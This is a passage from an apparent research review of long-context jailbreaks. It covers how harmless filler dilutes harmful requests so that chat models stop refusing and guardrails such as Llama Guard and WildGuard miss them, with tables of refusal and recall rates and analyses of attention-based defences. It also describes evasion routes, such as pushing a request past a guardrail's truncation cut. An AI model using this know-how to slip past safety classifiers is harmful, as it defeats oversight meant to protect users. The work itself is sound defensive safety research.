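| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% / 10.9% | 57.5% / 16.5% |
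| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% / 9.0% | 28.5% / 23.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% / 85.9% | 99.0% / 77.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% / 36.5% | 84.0% / 47.5% |

The refusal rate fell in every case, but by very different amounts. The researchers compressed the whole request and added no filler, so the harmful share was 100% and this was not a context-dilution jailbreak. Most real systems compress only the documents and leave the user's request as ordinary text. The experiment is relevant because it separates the content of a request from the signal that makes a model refuse it. The researchers measured only refusals, so some of the compressed requests may have led to useless answers.

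Nguyen and Lin also measured the refusal signal in the two models that used ICAE. On harmful requests that the models normally refused, the signal was strongly positive without compression and negative with it. They restored refusal rates to near their original levels by adding a correction to the compressed text before the models read it, without retraining them. The models were evidently still able to refuse, but the compressed input had failed to trigger a refusal.

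One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. The signal also turned negative in Llama-2-7B, yet that model still refused 85.9% of the compressed requests in the researchers' own test set. The researchers fitted their measure of the signal to uncompressed text, and it may not carry over to compressed activations. Or Llama 2 may refuse through another mechanism that the measure doesn't capture. In either case, a fall along one direction in the activations may not fully explain why a model complies.

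## Why does refusal training miss this case?

Refusal training probably misses this case because it includes few examples of harmful requests hidden in long text. Developers teach refusal mostly with short prompts, where the harmful request makes up most of the text. They teach models to handle long documents mostly with tasks where the right response is to answer. Adding long examples to safety training makes models safer, but in the most detailed test so far, more than half of the gain came from safety examples without long text.

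### What the training examples look like

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives figures for the training data of the Llama 3 family, which includes Llama-3.1-8B. Long documents made up only 0.11% of the example answers that the models learned to imitate. These examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, compared with 846 for the whole set, so they account for roughly 5% of its tokens. In preference training, where a model learns from comparisons between answers, the average prompt had 44.5 tokens, or about 33 words.

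The figures for imitation training cover only the helpfulness data, so they don't give the length of the safety examples. But Meta also included adversarial and borderline requests in preference training, which used only short contexts.

Suppose that every harmful example is a short request with a refusal right after it. At least three rules fit such examples equally well:

- refuse if most of the prompt is harmful
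- refuse if the text just before the answer is harmful
- refuse if any request in the prompt is harmful

Only the third rule works when a short request comes at the start of a long harmless text, and the short examples don't favour that rule over the others. Shah and colleagues found that two small models refused more often when the request came last, which is what the second rule would produce.

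The long examples teach a model to find the relevant passage in a long text and use it, but give it no practice in finding a passage and declining to act on it. Meta's consisted of summaries, reasoning about code, and questions about documents. For the questions, an earlier Llama model wrote questions and answers about an 8,000-token chunk of a document, and the new model then trained on them with the whole document as context. Cohere used a similar method for *Command A* (2025), with training lengths of 16,000 and 256,000 tokens.

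It's hard to predict how well training on short examples carries over to long text. When Meta trained Llama 3 to imitate only short examples, its ability on long documents fell significantly, but preference training on short examples caused no such drop.

### Safety that generalises less widely than ability

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. One is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. The other is mismatched generalisation, where a model can follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse, because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. The paper's main example of this was encoded requests, which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read but did not reliably refuse.

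They also listed "distractor" instructions, meaning many random requests in a row, as a case that safety training misses. This is an early technique similar to context dilution. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on more than 96% of their test prompts, but that figure isn't for distractors alone. Any on-topic answer also counted as a success, whatever its quality.

Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could make the mismatch worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. A longer context window is one such ability, and Meta extended Llama 3's from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens at the end of pretraining. Meta had a similar problem with languages, since safety training in English did not readily transfer to other languages and each one needed its own data.

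The warning has proved only partly right. Most of the newer models that Fu and colleagues tested still refused explicit harmful requests placed in 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. This may be because developers added long examples to safety training, or because refusal generalises better in more capable models, but we can't tell which from the test scores.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks a model resists one at a time may succeed together. Kim and colleagues' results on the Llama models fit this proposal, because harmless filler made an adversarial instruction far more effective. However, the results don't include a test of the filler without that instruction.

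### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A second account from the same period concerns the model's answer instead of its prompt. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. At each position in a harmful answer, they measured how much the two models' predictions differed:

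difference = sum over possible next tokens of p_safe × ln(p_safe ÷ p_pretrained)

Here p_safe and p_pretrained are the probabilities that the two models give to a token, and the difference is zero if the models agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins.

Changing only the first few words of a model's answer can be enough to make it refuse. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When researchers started its answers with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Starting a safety-trained model's answers with several harmful tokens had the opposite effect, raising its rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50%.

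Qi and colleagues trace this to gaps in the training data. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful advice and then refuse. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it isn't penalised for continuing one.

They did not test long prompts. But if a refusal depends on the first few tokens, filler only has to change the model's behaviour on those tokens. Once the model has begun to answer, safety training does little to stop it. This would explain why modestly weakening the refusal signal could lead to a complete harmful answer instead of a partial one.

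Later work has made safety training reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used preference training in stages, which suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as the standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models can still detect harm deep into an answer. The signal was much clearer when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn than in the answer's own words.

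The opening of an answer doesn't always determine the rest. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) used 110 HarmBench requests to test a model that had been fine-tuned on harmful data. For 68 of them, the model assigned a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 to opening with a refusal, yet 52 of those 68 answers went on to harmful content. A model with undamaged safety training may behave differently, but the result shows that a refusal has to continue past its first sentence.

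### One model before and after instruction tuning

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of how training changes a model's response to filler. They tested Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and refuse harmful ones. The base model, which had only been pretrained, was more vulnerable after harmful dialogues than after harmless ones. Instruction tuning made the model less vulnerable after harmful dialogues but more vulnerable after harmless ones.

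Meta's training data likely explains the first change. To counter many-shot jailbreaking, Meta added examples of safe answers after demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, and reports that this largely neutralised attacks with up to 256 demonstrations. This trained the model to refuse after harmful filler. If the training included no similar examples with harmless filler, the model's resistance might not extend to it.

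That doesn't explain why harmless filler became more dangerous. Training on harmless instructions may be responsible. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned seven chat models on ordinary data. Training on the instruction dataset Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs and raised harmful compliance by a median of 22 percentage points. Narrower task data mostly had little effect. A harmless dialogue in the prompt could have a similar but smaller effect to the Alpaca training, since it shows an assistant answering whatever the user asks. This is a conjecture, and the experiment did not use long prompts.

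The two versions of Llama-3.1-8B have the same architecture, so the comparison shows that training can change which filler is dangerous. It can't show which part of the training is responsible, because instruction tuning combines helpfulness data, safety data and long documents. It also can't show that other models change in the same way. Even on one model, harmful compliance in the fine-tuning study varied by as much as 26 points between runs that differed only in their random seed.

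The base model's apparent safety after harmless dialogues is also hard to interpret, because the model may have continued the text without answering the request. The change after tuning may depend on the adversarial instruction in the prompts. A better test would add one kind of training data at a time, in several model families, and score whether each answer was usable.

### Adding long examples to safety training

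If missing examples are the cause, supplying them should help. In *LongSafety: Enhance Safety for Long-Context LLMs*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set of 17,000 long prompts with safe answers, averaging 40,900 tokens. This dataset is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name. Some prompts pair a harmless text with a harmful or misleading question, and these most resemble a context-dilution jailbreak. In others, some or all of the material is harmful.

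The researchers trained each of six small models on at most 8,000 examples, in 1,000 steps of eight. They cut the texts to 32,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after training. The first three columns of figures come from their own test with long prompts, and the last from SALAD-Bench, which has short prompts that include jailbreaks.

| Model | Long test, overall | Harmless text, harmful question | Partly harmful text | Short jailbreak test |
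| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 → 50.6 | 57.0 → 63.4 | 42.8 → 47.4 | 5.9 → 27.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48.8 → 52.2 | 56.7 → 66.2 | 52.5 → 43.5 | 7.4 → 40.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 → 66.5 | 36.5 → 62.2 | 60.7 → 66.3 | 7.3 → 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.7 → 42.8 | 33.5 → 38.0 | 50.4 → 58.2 | 12.7 → 47.3 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | 40.9 → 47.2 | 37.3 → 48.3 | 48.8 → 50.3 | 38.5 → 57.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 48.4 → 56.3 | 46.3 → 56.3 | 57.0 → 59.0 | 30.3 → 66.5 |

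Every model improved overall, by about eight points on average. The average gain was 11 points when only the question was harmful, but just two points when the harmful material was part of a longer text. Llama-3.2-3B became nine points less safe on partly harmful texts, although Huang and colleagues write that all the models improved in every category. The small gain on these texts is a bad sign for the remedy, because a model has to notice a harmful passage among harmless ones to catch a diluted request.

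The extra safety training did little harm to general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most half a point. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1.6 points on one of two long-document tests and gained on the other. None of the tests measured over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from such training.

The researchers also made a shortened version of their safety examples by removing the long texts and keeping the questions and answers. They mixed each version separately with ordinary long-document training and compared the results on two models. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 43.2% to 50.4% with the shortened examples and to 54.5% with the long ones. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 51.4% to 59.1% and 63.7%, respectively. The shortened examples gave more than 60% of the full gain on each model, so much of the problem was a lack of practice with these kinds of questions at any length. The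 long texts added four to five points on both models, which is modest for a test of about 1,000 questions.

The long examples made a much larger difference on the short jailbreak test, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 33.7% with them and 13.8% without. If length were the only problem, the long examples should not have helped so much on short prompts. Jailbreak prompts often surround a request with other text, so the long examples may have taught the models to look for a request within surrounding text.

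All these results on long prompts come from multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the safe option out of four might still comply when it writes freely, so the improvements would have to appear in open-ended answers before a developer could rely on them.

Published work since then seems to deal mostly with related problems. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of many-shot attacks and ordinary conversations, which again trains against harmful filler. Fu and colleagues tested two training methods on a small reasoning model, and these restored refusal of explicit requests but greatly increased over-refusal.

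### Other explanations

Related filler may make a request look legitimate. A question about a crime can seem like research when it follows an article on the subject. This would be a case of what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, and length would matter little. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply early in Lu and colleagues' length test, which fits this explanation. But random words also made models less safe, and they can't make a request look legitimate.

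A model may also overlook the harmful request in the long text, which could explain why it doesn't refuse but not why it gives a harmful answer. Huang and colleagues' test partly distinguishes this failure from noticing the harm and still responding unsafely, since some of the wrong options show awareness of the harm and others don't. Before the extra training, Llama-3.1-8B chose an option that showed no awareness 37% of the time and one that showed awareness but was still unsafe about 20% of the time. After the training, the first figure fell to about 28%, while the second was about 22%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second figure fell from 19% to 10%, so the same training examples seem to have corrected different faults in the two models.

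Finally, the architecture may limit refusal however the model is trained. Attention scores have an upper limit, so at some length a short request must get too little weight. But training changed the results in both Kim and colleagues' comparison and Huang and colleagues' experiment, even though the architecture stayed the same. If there is a hard limit, several newer models haven't reached it at 64,000 tokens.

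Differences between tasks don't clearly support the idea that long-document training makes models too willing to answer. Lu and colleagues found that models responded safely in 46.3% of long question-answering cases on average, but in fewer than 30% of cases that asked for a summary, a rewrite, new text or a list of ideas. If training on document questions were the main cause, question answering should have been among the least safe tasks. This evidence is weak, though, because the harmful instructions also differed between tasks.

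One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train three copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals. They would leave the requests short for the first copy, add unrelated filler for the second, and add related filler for the third. They would then test all three copies at several lengths, using free-form answers, and also test harmless requests in the same positions.

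| Explanation | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Missing training examples | Training with filler restores refusals in long prompts, even on new subjects, and training without it does not |
| Apparent legitimacy | A short related text weakens refusals as much as a long one, and training with unrelated filler does not help |
| Lost request | The model overlooks harmless requests about as often as it fails to refuse harmful ones, and rarely gives a harmful answer |
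| Architectural limit | Refusals fail beyond a certain length in all three copies, however long the training examples |

The last result would need a second check, since more or better training might still succeed. Researchers could change the attention mechanism, keep the training the same and see whether the limit changed. They would also have to measure over-refusal, because a model that learned to refuse every long prompt would appear perfectly safe if tested only on harmful requests.

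## Do safety classifiers have the same weakness?

Guardrails have the same weakness, and it is severe in many of them. *LongGuard* reports that the share of unsafe samples caught by open guardrails fell by 50 percentage points on average as the text around each sample grew from 256 to 32,768 words. A conflict between helpfulness and safety, which is one explanation for jailbreaks of chat models, can't explain these misses because guardrails only have to label text. A lack of long training examples still could, since developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short text.

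Many guardrails can't process a long prompt all at once. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes one such classifier, gives the usual context window as 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If a service cuts longer inputs to fit, an attacker can use harmless text to push the harmful request past the cut, so the guardrail never receives it. This method works without dilution, which matters when a guardrail receives the whole input and still labels it safe.

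### Unsafe samples in Wikipedia text

*LongGuard* uses labelled samples of safe and unsafe prompts and model responses from 17 public safety benchmarks. It places each sample in passages from English Wikipedia, at one of five positions from the very start to the very end. To keep harmful material out of the filler, it first screens the passages with several guardrails and drops any passage that at least one of them flags. The main test has 30,400 inputs at eight lengths.

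The table gives the unsafe recall of eight of the guardrails at five of those lengths.

| Guardrail | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 78.5% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
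| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.4% | 47.3% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 21.6% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

WildGuard caught 1,900 of 2,200 unsafe inputs at the shortest length and two at the longest.

The average fall of 50 points covers 15 sets of results from 13 guardrails. Two Qwen models have a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so the researchers scored each under a strict and a loose setting. With only the strict settings, the average fall is 51 points. *LongGuard* describes the decline as monotonic, but three guardrails improve on the longest inputs. NemotronGuard V2 rises from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768, NemotronGuard V3 rises by about three points at the end, and Llama Guard 4 rises by a fraction of a point.

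Safe recall, the percentage of safe samples that a guardrail labels safe, changed by only about one point on average because increases and decreases largely cancelled out. It rose in 11 of the 15 sets of results, because a guardrail that labels nearly everything safe is right about the safe samples. ShieldGemma, for example, labelled every input safe at the two longest lengths. Safe recall fell in the other four sets, mainly because the guardrails gave answers with no readable label, which the researchers counted as errors. At the longest length, 40% of WildGuard's answers and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's had no readable label. This doesn't explain WildGuard's near-zero recall on unsafe inputs, though, because it labelled almost all of them safe when it did give a readable label.

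A guardrail that misses most unsafe samples can still flag them more often than safe ones. At 32,768 words, Llama Guard 3 flagged 14.5% of unsafe samples and 1.8% of safe ones. It flagged samples much less often than at 256 words, but an unsafe sample was still about eight times as likely to be flagged as a safe one.

### Why some guardrails hold up better

Good results on short text do not reliably predict good results on long text. *WildGuard* (2024) reports that its guardrail, also called WildGuard, had an average F1 score of 86.1 across five public tests of harmful prompts, against 84.6 for GPT-4 and 80.0 for the best other open tools. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Yet on long text, WildGuard's performance fell more than that of any other guardrail tested.

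The size of the context window explains some of the worst figures. ShieldGemma is a version of Gemma 2, which has a window of 8,192 tokens (*Gemma 2*, 2024). An input of 16,384 words is about 22,000 tokens, so ShieldGemma's zeros are weak evidence of dilution. However, its recall had already dropped from 41% to 7% at 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens, which fits well within the window.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, the most robust guardrail in the test, also works differently from most of the others. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model reads a written policy along with the content and reasons about how the policy applies. An ordinary guardrail has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

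Reasoning can't fully explain why GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B did better, because recall fell by 44 points for GuardReasoner and 63 for NemotronReasoning, which also reason before they answer. The underlying model may matter more. OpenAI built GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B from GPT-oss-20b, which still refused nearly all explicit requests in 64,000 tokens of old books when Fu and colleagues tested it. About two-thirds of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's drop in recall came between 16,384 and 32,768 words, so its recall may well fall further on longer inputs.

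### Dilution or length?

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, the researchers made a second set of inputs by repeating the unsafe sample to reach each length. The harmful share stays at 100%, and only the length changes.

With copies, average recall fell 18 points, from 85.4% at 256 words to 67.5% at 32,768. With harmless filler, it fell 51 points, from 76.0% to 25.1%. At the same length of 32,768 words, recall was 42 points lower with filler than with copies, so dilution lowers recall more than length does.

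On the simplest reading, length accounts for about a third of the fall and dilution for the rest, but this split is rough. Repeating the harmful text gives a guardrail more chances to catch it, which could make the effect of length look smaller than it is. But thousands of words of repetition are also unlike ordinary text, and a guardrail may fail on them for reasons other than length. A better control would increase the length while keeping the harmful share fixed, for example at 10%.

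In the main test, recall also fell as the harmful share of the input shrank. When the unsafe sample made up at least half of the input, the guardrails caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. These figures fit the dilution account but don't independently support it, because very low shares occur only in long inputs. A 100-word sample makes up less than 0.5% of the input only if the input is longer than 20,000 words.

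Results on two published attacks are more informative. The researchers turned the same 80 HarmBench requests into many-shot jailbreaks and into prompts in the style of Shah and colleagues' haystack attack, then tested six guardrails on both sets. The haystack prompts averaged about 4,600 words and the many-shot prompts about 26,000. One guardrail, YuFeng-XGuard, caught only 11% of the many-shot prompts because the example dialogues led it to give unreadable answers. The other five caught an average of 86% of the many-shot prompts but only 63% of the haystack prompts, even though the many-shot prompts were almost six times as long. This makes sense if dilution is the main problem, since nearly all the text in a many-shot prompt is harmful.

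Length also mattered for the many-shot prompts. The six guardrails' average recall fell from 93% on the shortest prompts to 39% on the longest, and YuFeng-XGuard's unreadable answers can account for at most 17 points of that 54-point drop.

Length can also be the larger problem, depending on how a classifier works. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail that requires no training. It compares a language model's activations at the last token of a prompt with those for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, all short. On average, the guardrail gave a random unsafe prompt a higher risk score than a random safe one 74% of the time for prompts of up to 256 tokens, and 55% of the time for prompts of more than 1,000. Guessing would give 50%.

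Those prompts were long to begin with and harmful throughout. A separate text classifier detected the harm about equally well in the first, middle and final 256 tokens, so there was little dilution to explain the drop. When Ronchetti used longer reference examples, the figure for the same prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.72. The activations evidently change with length, so a long prompt no longer resembles short examples of the same kind. A trained guardrail may be less sensitive to this shift because it doesn't compare prompts with a fixed set of short examples.

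### Can a guardrail make up for the model's failures?

Even a weakened guardrail stops some attacks. Llama Guard 3 caught 60% of the haystack prompts. Shah and colleagues' attack succeeded 58.8% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, so if the guardrail's misses were unrelated to the model's failures, the two together would let through

58.8% × (1 − 0.60) ≈ 23%

of the requests. That is about the rate for the plain request with no guardrail. The assumption is doubtful in this case, because Llama Guard 3 is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and may share its blind spots.

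The results on position are more encouraging, because the best position for getting a request past the chat model is a relatively poor one for getting it past the guardrail. The chat models in the haystack experiment refused least when the request came first, while guardrails caught unsafe samples most often at the very start or end of an input and least often in the middle. For prompts, that gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, the end position lost some of its advantage, as recall there fell from 55% to 31%. WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly everything in long inputs, so position made almost no difference for them.

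Filler on a related subject raised the guardrails' average recall by two to four points compared with random filler, the reverse of the usual pattern in chat models. *LongGuard* suggests that text on a risky subject primes the guardrail to detect harm, but does not test this explanation. The effect is too small to deter an attacker from using related filler.

### From attention to the wrong label

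To study the mechanism, the researchers looked inside six guardrails: Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. They took measurements at the last input token, just before each guardrail gives its label.

As the input grew, the unsafe sample lost attention to the filler, by the factor of three to five mentioned earlier, and the guardrails' preference for the "unsafe" label weakened too. The researchers measured that preference as

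margin = score for "unsafe" − score for "safe"

A positive margin produces the label "unsafe". In all six guardrails, the average margin on unsafe samples shrank as the filler grew. In several, the margins of many unsafe samples dropped below zero, so the guardrails labelled them safe.

When the filler was copies of the unsafe sample, attention to the unsafe text rose with length and the margin did not shrink systematically. The rise in attention is almost automatic, since the copies fill the input. The stable margin is more informative, but it is hard to reconcile with the 18-point fall in recall on the same kind of input. Perhaps most of that fall came from guardrails outside this group of six.

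Attention, margin and recall could also fall together simply because length affects each of them separately. The researchers checked this with partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities *x* and *y* are related after allowing for a third, *z*:

partial r = [r(x,y) − r(x,z) × r(y,z)] ÷ √([1 − r(x,z)²] × [1 − r(y,z)²])

Here *z* is the logarithm of the input length. There are 48 data points, one for each guardrail at each length. Controlling for length lowered the correlation between attention and margin from 0.76 to 0.65, between margin and recall from 0.88 to 0.83, and between attention and recall from 0.73 to 0.56, so a shared dependence on length doesn't explain the whole pattern.

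This doesn't prove that diluted attention lowers recall by shrinking the margin. The correlation between margin and recall is partly built in, because the sign of the margin determines the label. The 48 points also come from only six guardrails. After allowing for length, much of the remaining variation is probably between guardrails, and better training could give a guardrail both higher attention to unsafe text and a larger margin. *LongGuard* also describes its evidence as "not strict causality".

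In the two NemotronGuard models, recall partly recovered on the longest inputs even though the heads that attended most to the unsafe sample kept losing attention to it, so something else must also affect the label. Changing attention directly is a better test of whether it affects recall. Amplifying attention in selected heads raised recall by up to 6.4 points.

### Heads that still single out the unsafe text

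Attention to the unsafe sample varied widely among heads, which averages over all the heads don't show. At 256 words, the 5% of heads that attended most to the sample supplied between 28% and 52% of the attention it received. At 32,768 words, the total attention was smaller, but the top 5% still supplied between 34% and 51% of it.

To find heads that favour the unsafe sample at every length, the researchers calculated

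selectivity = (attention on the sample ÷ its tokens) ÷ (attention on the filler ÷ its tokens)

A head with a selectivity of 1 gives a token in the sample no more weight than a token in the filler. In the simplified softmax formula, selectivity equals exp(*d*), so it measures how well a head resists dilution. The researchers ranked the heads by selectivity at each length and kept the 5% with the best average rank. Most of these heads lie between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers.

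They also compared each guardrail with the general model it was trained from. At 32,768 words, ranking the heads by attention to the unsafe sample gave a similar order in both models, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.96. But the top 5% of heads accounted for 8 to 20 percentage points more of that attention in the guardrail. Guardrail training seems to have strengthened existing heads instead of creating new ones.

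These heads may respond to any passage that differs from the text around it, rather than specifically to harm. The researchers measured them only on unsafe samples, where the user's request looks very different from the surrounding encyclopaedia text, so a head that detects only that difference would score just as well. Measuring the same heads on safe requests in the same filler would show whether they respond to harm.

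### Other kinds of filler

The researchers repeated the test on the six guardrails with 800 of the samples and three other kinds of filler. The table compares the guardrails' average unsafe recall in this repeat with their average in the main test, which used more samples.

| Filler | 256 words | 32,768 words | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English Wikipedia (main test) | 78.6% | 28.8% | 49.8 |
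| Real chatbot conversations | 68.7% | 27.3% | 41.3 |
| Source code | 83.7% | 49.0% | 34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 38.7% | 33.0 |

Recall fell steeply in every case, so the weakness isn't limited to English encyclopaedia text. The guardrails did best with code and worst with conversations, even though the samples were the same. A request probably stands out more in code than among other people's requests. This would fit the finding in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* that models confuse a question with others around it.

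All of these inputs are artificial. The researchers inserted each sample into text written for another purpose, whereas a real user's long prompt usually has some connection to the request. They had also removed every Wikipedia passage that set off a guardrail, which made the remaining filler unusually easy to label safe, so false alarms could be more common on ordinary long documents than in the main test.

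### General models as classifiers

A service can also ask a general language model to look for harmful text. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B numbered lists of up to 200 sentences from social media and Wikipedia comments, and asked which ones were harmful. When they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed, all three models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences the models picked were harmless.

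The models still estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, but they seemed to lose track of where those sentences were in the list. Locating every harmful sentence is harder than a guardrail's task, since a model that finds only one of ten could still label the whole input correctly. The dilution was also mild, with at least 5% of the text harmful in most of these tests.

Larger models can do much better. Kramár and colleagues compared their cyberattack probes with general Gemini models on short prompts and on prompts padded with code to as much as a million tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks each classifier missed. Both probes in the table were trained only on short prompts.

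| Classifier | Missed in short prompts | Missed in long prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% |

Flash and Pro did slightly better on the long prompts, though perhaps only because those prompts contained a different set of harmful requests. Their results still show that a classifier can find a short request in an enormous prompt, at least when the request concerns cyberattacks and the filler is code.

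Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a comparably capable model could double the cost of running the service. OpenAI instead uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning classifier should review. In such an arrangement, if a small classifier confidently labels a diluted request safe, the stronger one never reviews it.

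## Can a model be made to attend to the harmful request?

A model can be made to attend to the harmful request to some extent. When researchers sharpened the attention of guardrails, they caught more harmful requests in long inputs, though still far fewer than in short ones. Other changes to attention made chat models much harder to jailbreak, but almost all tests of those changes used short prompts, so it is unclear how much they would help against long harmless filler.

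### How sharpening changes the attention share

Attention sharpening lowers the temperature of the softmax function. The temperature *T* divides every attention score before the exponential:

weight of token i = exp(s_i ÷ T) ÷ [exp(s_1 ÷ T) + exp(s_2 ÷ T) + … + exp(s_n ÷ T)]

Ordinary attention has a temperature of 1. A lower temperature widens the gaps between scores, so weight moves from low-scoring tokens to high-scoring ones. In the simplified case from earlier, where *m* harmful tokens each score *d* points higher than *N* filler tokens, the formula becomes

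attention share = m·exp(d ÷ T) ÷ [m·exp(d ÷ T) + N]

With 20 harmful tokens, a lead of 3 points and 20,000 filler tokens, the request gets 2% of the attention at the ordinary temperature. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the lead to 6 points and raises the share to about 29%. With only 200 filler tokens, the request would get 67% at the ordinary temperature. Reaching that share with 20,000 filler tokens would require a temperature of about 0.39, and with a million, about 0.26.

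This calculation assumes that no filler token scores higher than the harmful tokens. Suppose the prompt also contains ten filler tokens that score 4 points higher than the rest of the filler, and so one point higher than the harmful tokens.

| Temperature | Request's share without the ten tokens | Request's share with them | Share of the ten tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
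| 0.5 | 29% | 14% | 52% |
| 0.2 | over 99% | 1% | 99% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the request still gains attention, but ten tokens out of more than 20,000 receive more than half of it. At 0.2, the request gets less attention than it did without sharpening. Sharpening favours the tokens that already score highest, so strong sharpening helps only in heads where the request outscores the highest-scoring filler, not just the average filler.

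In some jailbreaks, the model attends most strongly to text the attacker has added. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traced the success of optimised suffixes to the attention the model gives them just before it begins its answer.

### Sharpening every head

Hu and colleagues apply the same temperature to every head while the model writes its answer. This redistributes attention within the prompt, whose total attention they keep unchanged. The method requires no training or extra passes through the model, but it does require control over the attention computation, which a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model doesn't have.

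They tested the method on four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using prompts from four kinds of jailbreak that had already succeeded. They compared it with Token Highlighter, which weakens the model's representation of the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak, and SmoothLLM, which makes 20 randomly changed copies of the prompt and combines the answers. The win rate in the table is the percentage of 805 ordinary instructions for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

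| Defence | Average attack success rate | Average win rate | Extra computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 83.2% | None |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | One forward and one backward pass, plus memory for gradients |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 times as many passes |

On average, sharpening stopped about half of the attacks and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary instructions. Its effect varied widely between models, with 28% of attacks still succeeding on Gemma2-9B and 75% on Mistral-7B v0.2. Token Highlighter did slightly better on both averages, so sharpening's main advantage is that it needs less computation.

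Hu and colleagues' conclusion that sharpening is much better than SmoothLLM rests on an uneven comparison. They meant to adjust SmoothLLM until it stopped about as many attacks as sharpening did, but even the weakest setting they tried stopped far more. A weaker setting would probably have done less damage to ordinary answers.

The starting rate of 100% may also make every defence look better than it is. The researchers kept only prompts that had worked, and a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of those prompts might have failed on a second attempt even without a defence.

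A lower attack success rate doesn't show that the model detected the harmful request either. Hu and colleagues describe two ways in which sharpening could stop an attack. Attention may concentrate on the request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the attacker's text, so that the model misses the request and can't fulfil it. In the second case, the model is safe only because it fails at the task, as Mistral seemed to do in the haystack experiment. Measuring refusal rates and testing harmless requests in the same surrounding text would help to distinguish the two cases.

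The 805 instructions are also mostly short. To summarise a long report, a model must draw on many passages at once, so sharpening every head could harm performance more on that task than on these instructions, where the win rate fell by 2.4 points.

### Boosting the request in selected heads

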